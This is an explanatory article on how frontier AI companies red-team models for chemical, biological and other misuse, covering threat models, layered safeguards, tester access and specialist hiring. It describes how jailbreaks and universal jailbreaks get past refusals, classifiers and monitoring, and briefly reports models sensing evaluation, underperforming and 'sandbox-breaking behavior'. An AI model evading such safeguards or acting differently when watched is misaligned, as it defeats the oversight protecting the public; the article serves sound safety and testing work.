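# Red-teaming at frontier AI companies: specialist testers, misuse tests and the case for a legal duty

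## What red-teaming a frontier model means

In AI, red-teaming is structured testing in which people or programs act as adversaries to find harmful capabilities or weak safeguards. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, do much of this testing before release. For subjects such as chemistry, virology or explosives, they hire domain specialists, chosen more for their knowledge of the field than for their skill with AI.

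Andrew White, a chemical engineer, was an early red-teamer. OpenAI paid him to test GPT-4 before its release and, in the words of the University of Rochester's *GPT-4 Is Here* (2023), "try and make it do something bad". The university dates the start of this work to September 2022, half a year before the public saw the model. A chemist in this role might type what a would-be poisoner would type, use their knowledge of chemistry to assess the reply, and then choose the next question based on it. According to Business Insider, the whole group consisted of 50 experts, who spent six months asking the model dangerous and provocative questions.

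OpenAI included the results in its *GPT-4 System Card*. A company publishes a system card when it releases a model, to report the model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI had wanted to learn whether the model could give people the information they would need to develop, acquire or disperse chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It treated information as only one of the things a weapon-maker needs. Materials and laboratory equipment are also necessary, and export controls and licences often make them hard to get. So a chemist like White had the fairly narrow task of checking whether the model provided anything that a person could not find about as easily with a search engine.

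The testers disagreed on the answer. White saw a "significant risk" of people using GPT-4 for dangerous chemistry. Lauren Kahn, who studies weapons proliferation, also tested early versions of the model. She told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that its detailed, step-by-step replies were slightly novel, but "I didn't think it was that scary" (*What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things*, 2023). Nobody had rigorously compared GPT-4 with other ways of finding the same material, so both verdicts were only expert opinion.

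### The definitions and where the practice came from

The usual American definition of red-teaming comes from President Biden's order on AI, *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which describes it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities" in AI systems, often carried out under controlled conditions and with the developer's help. President Trump has since repealed the order (FedScoop, *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*), but its definition is still used. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) quotes it in full. OpenAI's *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024) gives the company's own definition, "a structured process for probing AI systems and products" to identify harmful capabilities, harmful outputs or threats to infrastructure.

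Both definitions are broad enough to include testing without an attacker, and OpenAI's covers cases where an innocent request produces a harmful result. For example, testers of its speech model GPT-4o found that the model sometimes began to imitate the user's voice without being asked. Work on misuse uses the term in a narrower sense, in which somebody plays the attacker.

The name "red team" comes from Cold War military exercises, in which a red team played the enemy against a blue team playing the home side. Computer security borrowed the idea, and organisations now hire people to attack them as a real intruder would, to learn whether their staff notice. In *AI Hacking in the White House's Executive Order*, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy points out that most traditional definitions still centre on imitating such attacks, and that the 2023 order used the term much more broadly.

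In red-teaming, a campaign is one effort with a set scope, model version, group of testers and end date. A threat model is a statement of who might cause which harm, with what skills and resources, and where the AI model could help. Ahmad and colleagues put this as a question: "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?"

### Four kinds of test that people confuse with it

Red-teaming a model is most similar to penetration testing. A penetration tester tries to break into a network or software, typically through a flaw in the code or a badly set password, and reports how they got in. At an AI company, a penetration tester might attack the servers that hold the model, while a red-teamer working on misuse types into the same chat window as any customer. The red-teamer's finding is the model's answer, and there may be no bug to patch because the software ran as its engineers built it.

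A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with fixed scoring, which evaluators can run in the same way on every model. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes a recent chemistry benchmark from the data company Scale AI, which tests whether models give help when the same answer could serve honest research or harm. Benchmarks are good for comparing models and for repeating a measurement later. *NIST Seeks Input on Draft AI Benchmark Evaluation Guidance* (Smith, 2026) reports that draft guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, recommends them for tasks that are structured, verifiable and stable over time, and describes them as weaker for tasks that are subjective, changing or have a human in the loop. A conversation with a malicious user has all three of these features. Unlike a fixed list of questions, a red-teamer can change course after a refusal.

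OpenAI told NIST that red-teaming alone cannot quantify how likely a model is to produce harmful content, or how severe the harm would be. So companies often turn red-teamers' findings into automated tests. Ahmad and colleagues report that after testers found gaps in the image generator DALL-E 3, OpenAI had GPT-4 write many more prompts like the testers' and built automated tests from the combined set.

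Expert probing is harder to tell apart from red-teaming, because the same specialists may do both. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) distinguishes red-teamers, who attack a model's safeguards, from experts who probe the model and rate how useful it would be for harm. The probing usually needs a helpful-only model, a version trained to answer every request, so that refusals do not hide what the model can do. For GPT-5 and the ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI asked a panel of specialists to try their own biological scenarios on a helpful-only model. They scored how much it would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice, and marked where it gave real help with individual steps and where it gave only a summary. White's sessions with early GPT-4 probably included a good deal of probing, though everyone called them red-teaming.

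The experts on that panel were estimating uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than with the other resources available to them. The 2023 order already reflected this idea when it singled out models that could substantially lower the barrier for non-experts to make or use CBRN weapons. An uplift trial measures uplift instead of relying on expert estimates. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) define human uplift studies as ones that measure the effect of AI access on human performance, through randomised controlled trials or similar methods.

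OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* describes an early trial of this kind on GPT-4. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 people with at least one university course in biology. It randomly assigned the members of each group to use either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4, and gave everyone the same tasks. OpenAI found at most a mild uplift, too small to be conclusive. The result is dated because GPT-4 is several generations old, but the trial had the control group that White and Kahn lacked. The method is still unsettled, and NIST has a draft on evaluating uplift open for comment until 22 February 2027.

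Much of the public dispute over chatbots and weapons comes from confusing these methods. In 2026 the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, whom an unnamed company had hired to test a chatbot before release, told The New York Times that it had given dangerous steps without being asked. Futurism's *Frontier AI Models Giving Specific, Actionable Instructions to Perpetrate Bioterror Attack* quotes Alex Sanderford, a safety executive at Anthropic, as responding that "plausible-sounding text" is very different from what a person would need in order to act. Both may be right, because Relman was reporting what a model had written and Sanderford was talking about uplift. One expert reading a transcript can find signs of uplift but cannot measure it.

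### Safeguards in layers

Several AI companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests before release could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons, according to the International AI Safety Report by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). When a company can no longer show that a model is incapable of giving such help, its case for release depends largely on its safeguards, meaning everything it has put in place to stop misuse.

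The safeguards apply to a request in a rough order. Trained refusal is part of the model, which the company rewards during training for declining certain requests. Classifiers are separate programs that screen the user's message, the model's reply or both, and can block an answer even when the model doesn't refuse. In monitoring, the company checks across conversations, often after the fact, for patterns that no single message would show. The last safeguard is account action, in which the company restricts or bans the user.

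A jailbreak is an input, or a series of them, that gets a model to give help it was trained to refuse. Jailbreaks are common. Digital Trends' *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots* reports that researchers at Cisco got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five conversational turns. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works across many harmful questions in a field. It is rarer than an ordinary jailbreak. It is also more serious, because a weapons project involves a long series of questions, and someone whose method works only once must start again for the next question.

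The layers of defence help each other when an attacker has to keep trying. In November 2026 the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published by the testing company Gray Swan, put the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds in getting help with chemical weapons at 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Even at 1.4%, fifty attempts would give about an even chance of at least one success, if the attempts were independent. But monitoring is meant to catch an account that makes fifty attempts to get help with chemical weapons.

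Monitoring can also be too late. Digital Trends reports that hundreds of users began asking ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons after an upgrade in the summer of 2025. Specialists who later read some of the conversations judged parts of the information dangerously accurate. OpenAI banned accounts, which stops further questions but can't take back the answers already given. In September 2026, Anthropic published a catalogue of eight months of misuse of its models, which The Irish Times covered under the headline *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026).

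A claim that testers "broke" a model means little unless we know which layers were switched on. A tester may persuade an early version to answer requests it should refuse, before any classifier is running. That reveals a real fault in one layer, but to show that a customer could do the same, the tester would also need to get a full and correct answer past the classifier and keep the account open long enough to ask the remaining questions. Testers cannot check all of this before release. Ahmad and colleagues note that versions from before deployment may lack the detection and enforcement that protect the finished product. The layers are also not fully independent, since wording that disguises a request from the model may also disguise it from a classifier.

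Models with downloadable weights are a separate case because the company can't screen requests with a classifier or ban users' accounts when people run the model on their own machines. Those users can also try to train the model to stop refusing. Before releasing its open model gpt-oss, OpenAI therefore trained it as an adversary might, to estimate how harmful others could make it, and had outside assessors review the method.

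### Who does the testing

Company staff usually test the model first, because they know it and can work on material that the company will not show outsiders. Some are domain specialists. Semafor's *Anthropic hires explosives expert to prevent misuse* (2026) describes an Anthropic job titled "Policy Manager, Chemical Weapons and High-Yield Explosives" and a similar one at OpenAI.

Individuals such as White and Relman join for a single campaign. They need not be weapons experts. The GPT-4 campaign covered much more than CBRN, so its testers included a Kenyan lawyer and a community-college writing teacher, both interviewed by the Financial Times (2023).

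Other testers work for specialist organisations such as Gray Swan, SecureBio, METR, Apollo Research and Irregular. An external assessor is an outside organisation that tests a company's models or reviews the company's own tests. Some experiments need computing power that few outsiders have, so an assessor may only be able to review them.

Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also test frontier models, but neither has direct power to regulate the companies. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026), UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to NIST's page. The new name follows an executive order that, according to ExecutiveGov's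 *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

Members of the public can take part through bounties, which pay for successful attacks, and through open competitions. Gray Swan lists 19 public challenges and 8.5 million red-teaming conversations. The remaining testers are AI models, which can write attacks and grade the replies in volumes no human team could manage. Specialists such as chemists are still needed, and Ahmad and colleagues expect that as models improve, people will need more knowledge to judge correctly how dangerous an answer is.

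## Choosing what to test and which version of the model

A campaign starts inside the company, before it recruits specialist testers. Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI plans one. Staff first list their open questions about the new model and the threat models they care about, and use these to decide which fields to test and whom to recruit. They then choose which version of the model to give the testers, prepare an interface and written instructions, and set a format for the testers' reports. After testing, staff sort the reports and build automated tests from some of them.

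Company staff first choose which fields to test, because they have seen the early test results and have expectations about where the model has improved. They also consider where earlier models broke the company's content rules and how people will probably use the new one. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritised the natural sciences, cybersecurity and power-seeking behaviour. For DALL-E 3, which makes pictures, it was more concerned with misinformation and bias. Outside specialists can add to the list once they start work, but by then the company has already decided which kinds of specialist to invite, so if the staff overlooked a field such as explosives, there may be no expert to raise it.

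In an exploratory campaign, testers get a description of the model and try whatever they like. A more structured campaign gives them the fields to test, the threat models and a set format for their results. Exploratory testing is better for turning up surprises, and OpenAI learned of the gaps in DALL-E 3 this way. But its results are harder to combine because each tester has asked different questions.

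OpenAI's testers typically submit the conversation, the type of harm, a risk rating (such as low, medium or high) and notes on how they chose the rating. The notes are probably the most useful part. Without them, a reader can't tell whether a chemist rated an answer "high" because it contained something rare or because it sounded alarming.

Results also depend on whether testers use the API or the consumer app. The API, which software developers use, lets a tester run many prompts by script, while the app shows what an ordinary user would see. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the company adds its own safety instructions, than through the API without them.

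### Turning "chemical risk" into a question

"Chemical risk" is too broad to test for directly. For the natural sciences, OpenAI starts by asking where the model changes the speed, accuracy, efficiency or cost of the work, or the expertise it requires. That question is a little narrower, but a tester would still need to know whose expertise it refers to and for what task.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two threat models that determine what to test. (Fable and Mythos are the same model. Anthropic offers Fable to the public with extra safeguards, and Mythos to vetted organisations with fewer.) For the first, CB-1, Anthropic asks whether the model would significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known kind of chemical or biological weapon and use it with catastrophic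 results. For CB-2, it asks whether the model could replace a world-leading specialist whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new kind of weapon.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, gives a rough idea of the scale. The CB-2 team might have millions of dollars and the support of people with recent doctorates from leading programmes. The team lacks skills that perhaps only hundreds of specialists in the world have. The harm in question would be at least as bad as COVID-19.

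Suppose a company wants to turn such a threat model into a test for CB-1 in chemistry. The actor is one person with a science degree, some savings and no colleagues. The stage is planning, before the person has bought anything. The missing skill is judgement, because the person can put together a plan from public sources but can't tell whether it would work. The campaign would then test whether the model, shown a faulty plan by someone like this, finds and corrects the fault.

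To test this, a chemist writes a plan with a known fault and presents it to the model in a novice's words, in several separate conversations. It counts as a finding if the model points out the fault and offers a correction the chemist judges to be right, and if the novice could not have found the same correction about as easily in a textbook or with a search engine. General chemistry does not count, and neither does confident approval of the faulty plan, although the company would want to know about that approval because it suggests the model would mislead a novice.

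Judgement is a realistic skill to assume an attacker lacks. Anthropic's red-teamers found that Mythos 5.1 tended to present optimistic plans and play down real obstacles until someone challenged it. Users who knew what to challenge caught more of the errors, while others carried them forward. A chemist who draws on their own expertise when testing the model may therefore get much better help than a novice would, and may overrate the danger from novices. Whoever writes the threat model has to specify who the tester is pretending to be.

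The company would learn almost nothing about CB-2 from the same correct answer, because the well-funded team already has people who can spot a faulty plan. The test for CB-2 has to be a task that takes more than ordinary competence. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic and Frontier Design Group, an outside organisation, used a defensive task as a stand-in. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to work out how to protect a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the biologists were experts in plant disease and three were general microbiologists.

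The expert teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell their submissions from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one of the expert teams on every measure. This is fairly strong evidence that the model can make up for missing expertise on this task, although there were only five teams and protecting a crop is not the same as building a weapon. The experts also noticed things the model missed, such as a trade-off between resistance genes.

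A threat model also needs a baseline. For CB-2, Anthropic's policy suggests comparing the team with one that has only the best AI models of 2023. If testers instead compare each new model with the one before it, every release looks like a small step, and the steps can add up to a large increase that no single test shows. The blogger thezvi raises this worry about Anthropic's biology tests in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. He agreed in November 2026 that Mythos 5.2 fell short of CB-2, but doubted that the company's method would catch a sudden change in advance.

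### Four levels of access

Once the company has decided what to test, it has to choose a version of the model that suits the test. Ahmad and colleagues describe four levels of access.

| Version | What testers can learn | How it can mislead them |
|---|---|---|
| Before release, without safeguards | What the model can do, early enough to influence its training | The model may be hard to use at this stage, so testers may underrate it. They learn nothing about how safe the product will be. |
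| Before release, with some safeguards | Whether trained refusals hold, and what later training has added to the model's abilities | A harmful answer may look like a failure of the product when a missing classifier would have blocked it. |
| Before release, with safeguards on both the model and the system around it | Whether an attack gets past refusals and classifiers together | Monitoring and account bans may still be missing. |
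| The released product | How all the safeguards work together, including bans and any tools connected to the model | Testers see what customers see, but customers have had access for as long as they have. |

A model "without safeguards" can be either one fresh from the first stage of training or a helpful-only model. The first hasn't learned to follow instructions well, so the helpful-only model, which has, usually gives a better idea of what a determined attacker could get if every safeguard failed.

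Even tests on helpful-only models can understate the danger. Anthropic noticed that its helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 refused or underperformed on a small share of harmful or dual-use biology tasks. The company also thought that the model's poor scientific judgement might be more pronounced in this version. It concluded that the refusals and weak answers made no significant difference to its overall assessment. But they make a low score harder to interpret, because the model could lack the ability or still be affected by its old refusal training.

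The released product can mislead testers about the same thing, for a different reason. When Fable's classifiers block a request, an older model answers it instead. In its June 2026 system card, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 scored far ahead of the older Claude Opus 4.8 on tests such as writing software exploits. It also reported that Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, because Opus 4.8 was often doing them. A tester who used only the public product could have concluded that the new model was no better at hacking than the old one. Fable 5.2 still works this way, with Opus 4.8 taking over for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anyone red-teaming such a product needs to record which model gave each answer.

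Most companies therefore need at least two versions for one campaign, one helpful-only and one protected. Anthropic went further with Mythos 5.1 and used several snapshots, copies of the model saved at different points in training. Its human red-teamers generally worked with an earlier helpful-only snapshot, while the automated tests for CB-2 ran on the final version. This is sensible, but the results come from slightly different models, so someone has to judge whether the earlier one was close enough to the final version.

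No level of access for testers solves the problem of a model recognising that it is being tested. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often expressed suspicion that they were being evaluated than any other recent Claude model did, and that Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

### Evaluation, review or probing

A company that wants outside help must also choose what kind. OpenAI uses three kinds besides red-teaming: independent evaluation, in which an outside team tests the model with its own methods; methodology review, in which outsiders examine the company's methods and results; and expert probing.

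Independent evaluation is the natural choice when outsiders already have a good test and can run it with the access the company can give. For GPT-5, for example, OpenAI arranged outside tests of the model's ability to work alone for long periods, deceive people, plan laboratory work and carry out cyberattacks. The testers included METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete, and SecureBio, which has a test of practical virology. Testers working on biology and cybersecurity received versions with and without safeguards. Some organisations could also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, to look for signs that it was deliberately underperforming.

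OpenAI added its panel of biology experts for GPT-5 because a fixed test would not have shown how the model helped with a scenario from beginning to end. But the results of such probing depend on the experts' judgement. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, points out that most of Anthropic's case for placing the model below CB-2 depends on weaknesses that people noticed while red-teaming it. Anthropic also has automated tests, but it plans to drop the one on evading DNA suppliers' checks because it doubts that the scores are good evidence of whether the designs would work in reality.

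For its open model gpt-oss, OpenAI wanted to know whether an attacker could train the model to reach "High" capability in biology or cybersecurity, a level defined in the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. OpenAI tried to do this itself, as Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. For biology, the researchers collected tasks related to creating threats and trained the model on them with access to a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. According to OpenAI's system card for gpt-oss, the company's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach High even after this training.

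Few outside organisations could have repeated the experiment, so OpenAI spent several weeks sharing its methods and results with outside assessors and collecting their recommendations. METR (2025) made 17. Some of the advice changed the final training process, and OpenAI published which recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the others.

In its review, METR could recommend additional tests or better ways of drawing out dangerous abilities only if they concerned catastrophic risk, used data that OpenAI could obtain and took no more than 14 business days. METR could also say that OpenAI's attack on the model looked too weak, but it could not mount a stronger one itself.

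OpenAI was probably right to choose a review here. An independent team with far less computing power might have failed to make the model dangerous and given false reassurance. But a methodology review is weaker evidence than a successful repeat of the experiment, and the difference matters for an open model because the company cannot take back the weights after release. Outsiders should run the test themselves if they can do it properly, and a methodology review makes most sense when an outside test would be too small to answer the question.

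### The access UK AISI received in 2025

UK AISI had more than a copy of the model to work with when it tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) lists what the company provided:

- prototypes of safeguards that it had not made public
- helpful-only versions of its models
- its internal guidance on what counts as biological misuse
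- the chain of thought of the AI models that monitor conversations for safety
- the option of having particular safeguards, and the enforcement of bans, switched off during testing

This let the testers examine each defence separately. With a helpful-only model, they could test whether a classifier blocked harmful answers without first having to get past the model's own refusals. The monitor's chain of thought could show them why it had let a message through, which an ordinary attacker would have to guess. The internal guidance helped them tell whether the company had meant to block a particular answer, such as one about a virus.

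UK AISI's team of red-teamers and biosecurity specialists looked for universal jailbreaks. They attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and they attacked again. The work began in May and continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, with meetings about once a week. OpenAI built special configurations to follow up on particular results, and the institute sent the company more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses.

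Real attackers have none of these advantages, and OpenAI acknowledges that they would have found some of the failures much harder to discover. This kind of access is therefore excellent for finding flaws to fix but poor for estimating how often an attacker would succeed. To estimate that, testers can count the warnings an attack would have set off. By the end of the most intensive period, developing a universal jailbreak triggered so many warnings that, according to OpenAI, UK AISI believed monitoring would probably have caught a real attacker and led to a ban. That estimate assumes OpenAI would act on the warnings in time.

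### When to test

Testing early gives the company time to act on the results, but the model may change before release. METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released, as thezvi notes. Its result therefore probably overstated what the public model could do. It is more worrying when a model improves after testing, because the results may then understate what it can do.

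Late testing is useful because the model and safeguards are nearly final, but if testers find something serious, the company may have only a few days to respond before launch. Some faults can be fixed in that time. OpenAI repaired the security flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent within one business day. A fault in what the model has learned may need new training and another round of tests, in which case the company must delay the release or rely on the other safeguards.

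One way around this is to give testers access twice. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent to learn how the system worked, and later attacked the released product. OpenAI did not tie its arrangement with UK AISI to one launch, so there was no single deadline. Both approaches suit a product that the company can keep changing. They would have been much less useful for gpt-oss, where everything important had to happen before release.

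The pace of releases makes the problem worse. Anthropic published the system card for Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) followed ten weeks later, on 9 November. Repeating every expensive test at that rate would be difficult. Anthropic says it may skip the most laborious ones, such as uplift trials, for models that do not advance the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its assessment. That is reasonable if the company correctly identifies those models, but it has to do so without the evidence the skipped tests would have provided.

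### What companies commit to test

A company's published safety framework lists the catastrophic risks the company will look for. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from other high-risk industries. The scores reflect what each company had committed to in writing, not how well it tested in practice. For identifying risks, OpenAI scored highest, at 32%. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI scored between 22% and 26%, although they had written quite different things.

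Google DeepMind had the widest scope. It was the only company of the twelve to cover cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and the automation of AI research. But it left itself more discretion than Meta did, with phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

Meta's framework was the most useful for planning a campaign. For each catastrophic outcome, Meta described a scenario and gave examples of the abilities a model would need to cause it. One scenario was a fully automated break-in to a large company's network that had up-to-date software and good security. A red-teamer could start designing tests from that description. Meta scored 41% for this kind of threat modelling, the highest of any company.

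xAI came second on threat modelling with 31%, but its record is a warning against reading too much into the scores. Its draft framework had specific capability thresholds, which it removed from the final version in August 2025. xAI also released its model Grok 4 without a model card, another name for a system card, after committing in its framework to share evaluation results.

Stelling and colleagues scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy. The current version, in force since July 2026, contains the detailed CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds, but Anthropic says there that it cannot yet specify which evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has crossed them. thezvi also complains that Anthropic reports higher numbers on the biology tests with each model and never says what number would have changed its mind. Anthropic could answer that fixing a number too early might mean measuring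 the wrong thing, as its doubts about the DNA test suggest. Still, it could say before each campaign what result would count as crossing the threshold, and revise that result for the next campaign.

Anthropic publishes a good deal about what it tested and on which version of the model. It also aims to make its internal red-teamers better at finding jailbreaks than all its bug bounty participants combined. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomed the greater openness of the third version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in February 2026, but noted that the policy still relied largely on the company's own reporting. In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

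Companies have differed more in what they tested than in their scores for identifying risks. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven companies and listed a human uplift trial only for Anthropic. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some groups had basic internet resources, and others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Theomparison listed no trial for Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI or OpenAI, although OpenAI had run its early trial on GPT-4.

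None of the twelve companies scored above 10% for open-ended red-teaming to discover kinds of risk they had not already listed, or for using red-teamers' findings to update their threat models. Amazon and G42, an Abu Dhabi company, were among the few even to suggest that red-teaming might reveal new kinds of risk. A chemist who finds a danger outside the brief can report it, but no company had committed in its framework to adding that danger to the next campaign.

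## Recruiting and contracting the specialists

Few people know enough about nerve agents or dirty bombs to judge a chatbot's answers about them, and AI companies now advertise for those people. In 2026, Axios' *Help wanted* counted 32 openings at Anthropic for people to prevent misuse of its models, in fields from explosives and nuclear weapons to financial scams. A spokesperson told Axios that the company has to name the exact harm in the job title to recruit the right candidates.

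### The jobs advertised in 2026

The job that drew the most press attention was Anthropic's *Policy Manager, Chemical Weapons and High Yield Explosives* (2026). Red-teaming is only part of the job. The manager designs tests of what Claude can do in these fields and writes the threat models behind them, but also checks user traffic for policy violations, responds quickly to dangerous requests and helps engineers build automated detection. Semafor reported that the new hire would help train Claude. That may be true indirectly, because Anthropic can use test results to train better refusals, but the listed duties are testing, policy and enforcement.

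Anthropic's enforcement analysts mostly deal with the released product. Its *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Radiological & Nuclear Harms* describes an analyst who investigates conversations with the model and runs the monitoring for that field. Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Chem & Explosives Harms* (2026) is the equivalent for chemistry. These analysts must decide whether a real customer was doing research or attempting harm, while a red-teamer makes up the conversation. The job titles are not a reliable guide, however, because Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst* for safety evaluations is a testing job, in which the analyst runs evaluations before a launch and looks for unexpected changes in the model's behaviour.

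OpenAI separates the work more clearly. Its *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist* leads biological red-teaming, shaping the questions and scenarios, deciding what counts as success and turning testers' reports into short judgements of risk. The specialist also runs the company's biology bounty. The *Researcher, Frontier Biological and Chemical Risks* does research on the Preparedness team, which measures dangerous capabilities and works on safeguards against them. The *Product Policy Biosecurity Policy Manager* helps decide what the company's products should do for biologists and who should get access to the more capable ones. This manager uses red-teamers' findings, but producing them is not the main part of the job.

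| Post | Main work | Experience sought | Salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: chemical weapons and explosives manager | Testing, policy and enforcement | Doctorate and 5–8 or more years preferred | $245,000–285,000 |
| Anthropic: radiological and nuclear analyst | Enforcement | 5 or more years, with a nuclear background and work against online abuse | $245,000–285,000 |
| Anthropic: safety evaluations analyst | Testing | Bachelor's degree or equivalent | $230,000–270,000 |
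| OpenAI: biological and chemical risk researcher | Research on capabilities and safeguards | First-hand red-teaming preferred | $295,000–445,000 |
| OpenAI: biosafety red-teaming specialist | Testing and the bounty | 8 years of technical CBRN work | $158,400–320,000 |
| OpenAI: biosecurity policy manager | Policy | 7 or more years, or equivalent depth | $261,000–290,000 |

Press reports of the pay disagree. For the OpenAI researcher, The Jerusalem Post gave a maximum of £335,000, or $455,000, while Axios gave $445,000, as in the table. Another copy of the advert, now closed, listed $310,000 to $460,000. OpenAI seems to have advertised the job at two rates, neither of which matches The Jerusalem Post's figure. The Next Web's *Anthropic's job ads read like a threat assessment* describes the pay for Anthropic's analysts as "mid-six-figure", which would normally mean about $500,000, but also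 puts it in the mid- to upper-$200,000s, which agrees with the adverts. Anthropic does pay more for some related work, such as a threat intelligence manager for CBRN, explosives and advanced weapons, which Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* lists at $375,000 to $455,000.

The Jerusalem Post also reported that the explosives job calls for at least five years' experience. Anthropic lists the doctorate and the years of experience as signs of a good fit, but its stated minimum is a bachelor's degree or equivalent. Konrad (2026) wrote about the advert on 21 January, more than a month before the war with Iran began, so the job was not a response to the war, which Sim mentions as background in *Anthropic Seeks Weapons Expert Amid Growing AI Safety Concerns*.

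OpenAI's salary range for the biosafety specialist starts at little more than half the researcher's minimum, although the company wants eight years of experience for the specialist role. The gap probably reflects competition for AI researchers more than the difficulty of the biology.

### What a specialist adds

A skilled jailbreaker can often get a model to write at length about a chemical weapon but may not be able to tell whether any of it would work. A chemist can see that a reaction in the answer wouldn't happen, or that the model has left out the stage at which trained people usually fail. The chemist can also tell when a correct and complete answer isn't dangerous because it is already in undergraduate textbooks. Without that judgement, a company could spend weeks on an alarming but useless answer and overlook a short one that solved a real problem in making the weapon.

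A chemist who has never attacked a model may accept a firm refusal as final when a jailbreaker would have had the answer a few messages later. A team with both kinds of tester, like UK AISI's in its tests of OpenAI's safeguards, can make up for what each lacks. The specialist might write the question and note what a correct answer must contain, and the jailbreaker would then try to get past the refusal. The specialist needs to check the answer again whenever the wording changes, because disguising a request can make the reply vaguer or wrong.

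OpenAI looks for both skills in one person in its advert for a *Red Team Specialist* in cybersecurity, a job that pays $198,000 to $320,000. Candidates need depth in either cybersecurity or the evaluation of AI models, and enough knowledge of the other to work with colleagues who specialise in it. They would have to distinguish mere breaches of policy from behaviour that creates real risk, taking into account whether the attack is feasible and reliable and what attackers can already do without the model. The skills are easier to combine in cybersecurity than in chemistry, because security specialists already write code and can often test an attack on a practice system. A chemist usually can't check a model's answer by making the weapon, so the company depends much more on the chemist's opinion.

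*Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025), an interview study of 17 people in or close to red-teaming in China, describes one way this kind of teamwork can fail. It cites earlier research in which AI developers often had domain experts collect data but gave them little say in design or decisions. In a weapons campaign, that would waste much of what the company is paying for, because a virologist who only grades answers to someone else's questions can't point out that the questions are about the easy part of the work.

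### Self-harm, child safety and extremism

Clinicians are better placed than chemists or hackers to judge some non-technical harms. A model talking to a suicidal teenager, for example, may harm the user by agreeing too readily or by failing to suggest help. OpenAI has a Global Physician Network and an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI to guide its work on mental health, but it lists them separately from its red-teaming, so their existence does not show that clinicians have taken part in it.

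Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Child Safety* (2026) offers the same $245,000 to $285,000 as most of the weapons posts. The analyst manages the review of suspected sexual exploitation of children, decides unclear cases and coordinates reports to outside bodies such as the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Anthropic prefers candidates who know the scales used to grade abuse material. This is enforcement work, but a red-teamer would need much of the same knowledge. Child-safety testers also face a legal limit that chemists do not. In most countries it is a crime to make or keep sexual images of children, so testers generally can't check whether an image generator will produce them by trying to make it do so.

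An expert on violent extremism would recognise slogans, coded references and recruitment styles that look harmless to other people. For instance, if a tester asks for a newsletter for a fictional youth club, the model might closely imitate a movement's propaganda without using a single violent word. A classifier that detects threats or instructions could miss this, and so could a tester who is good at jailbreaks but has never studied such groups.

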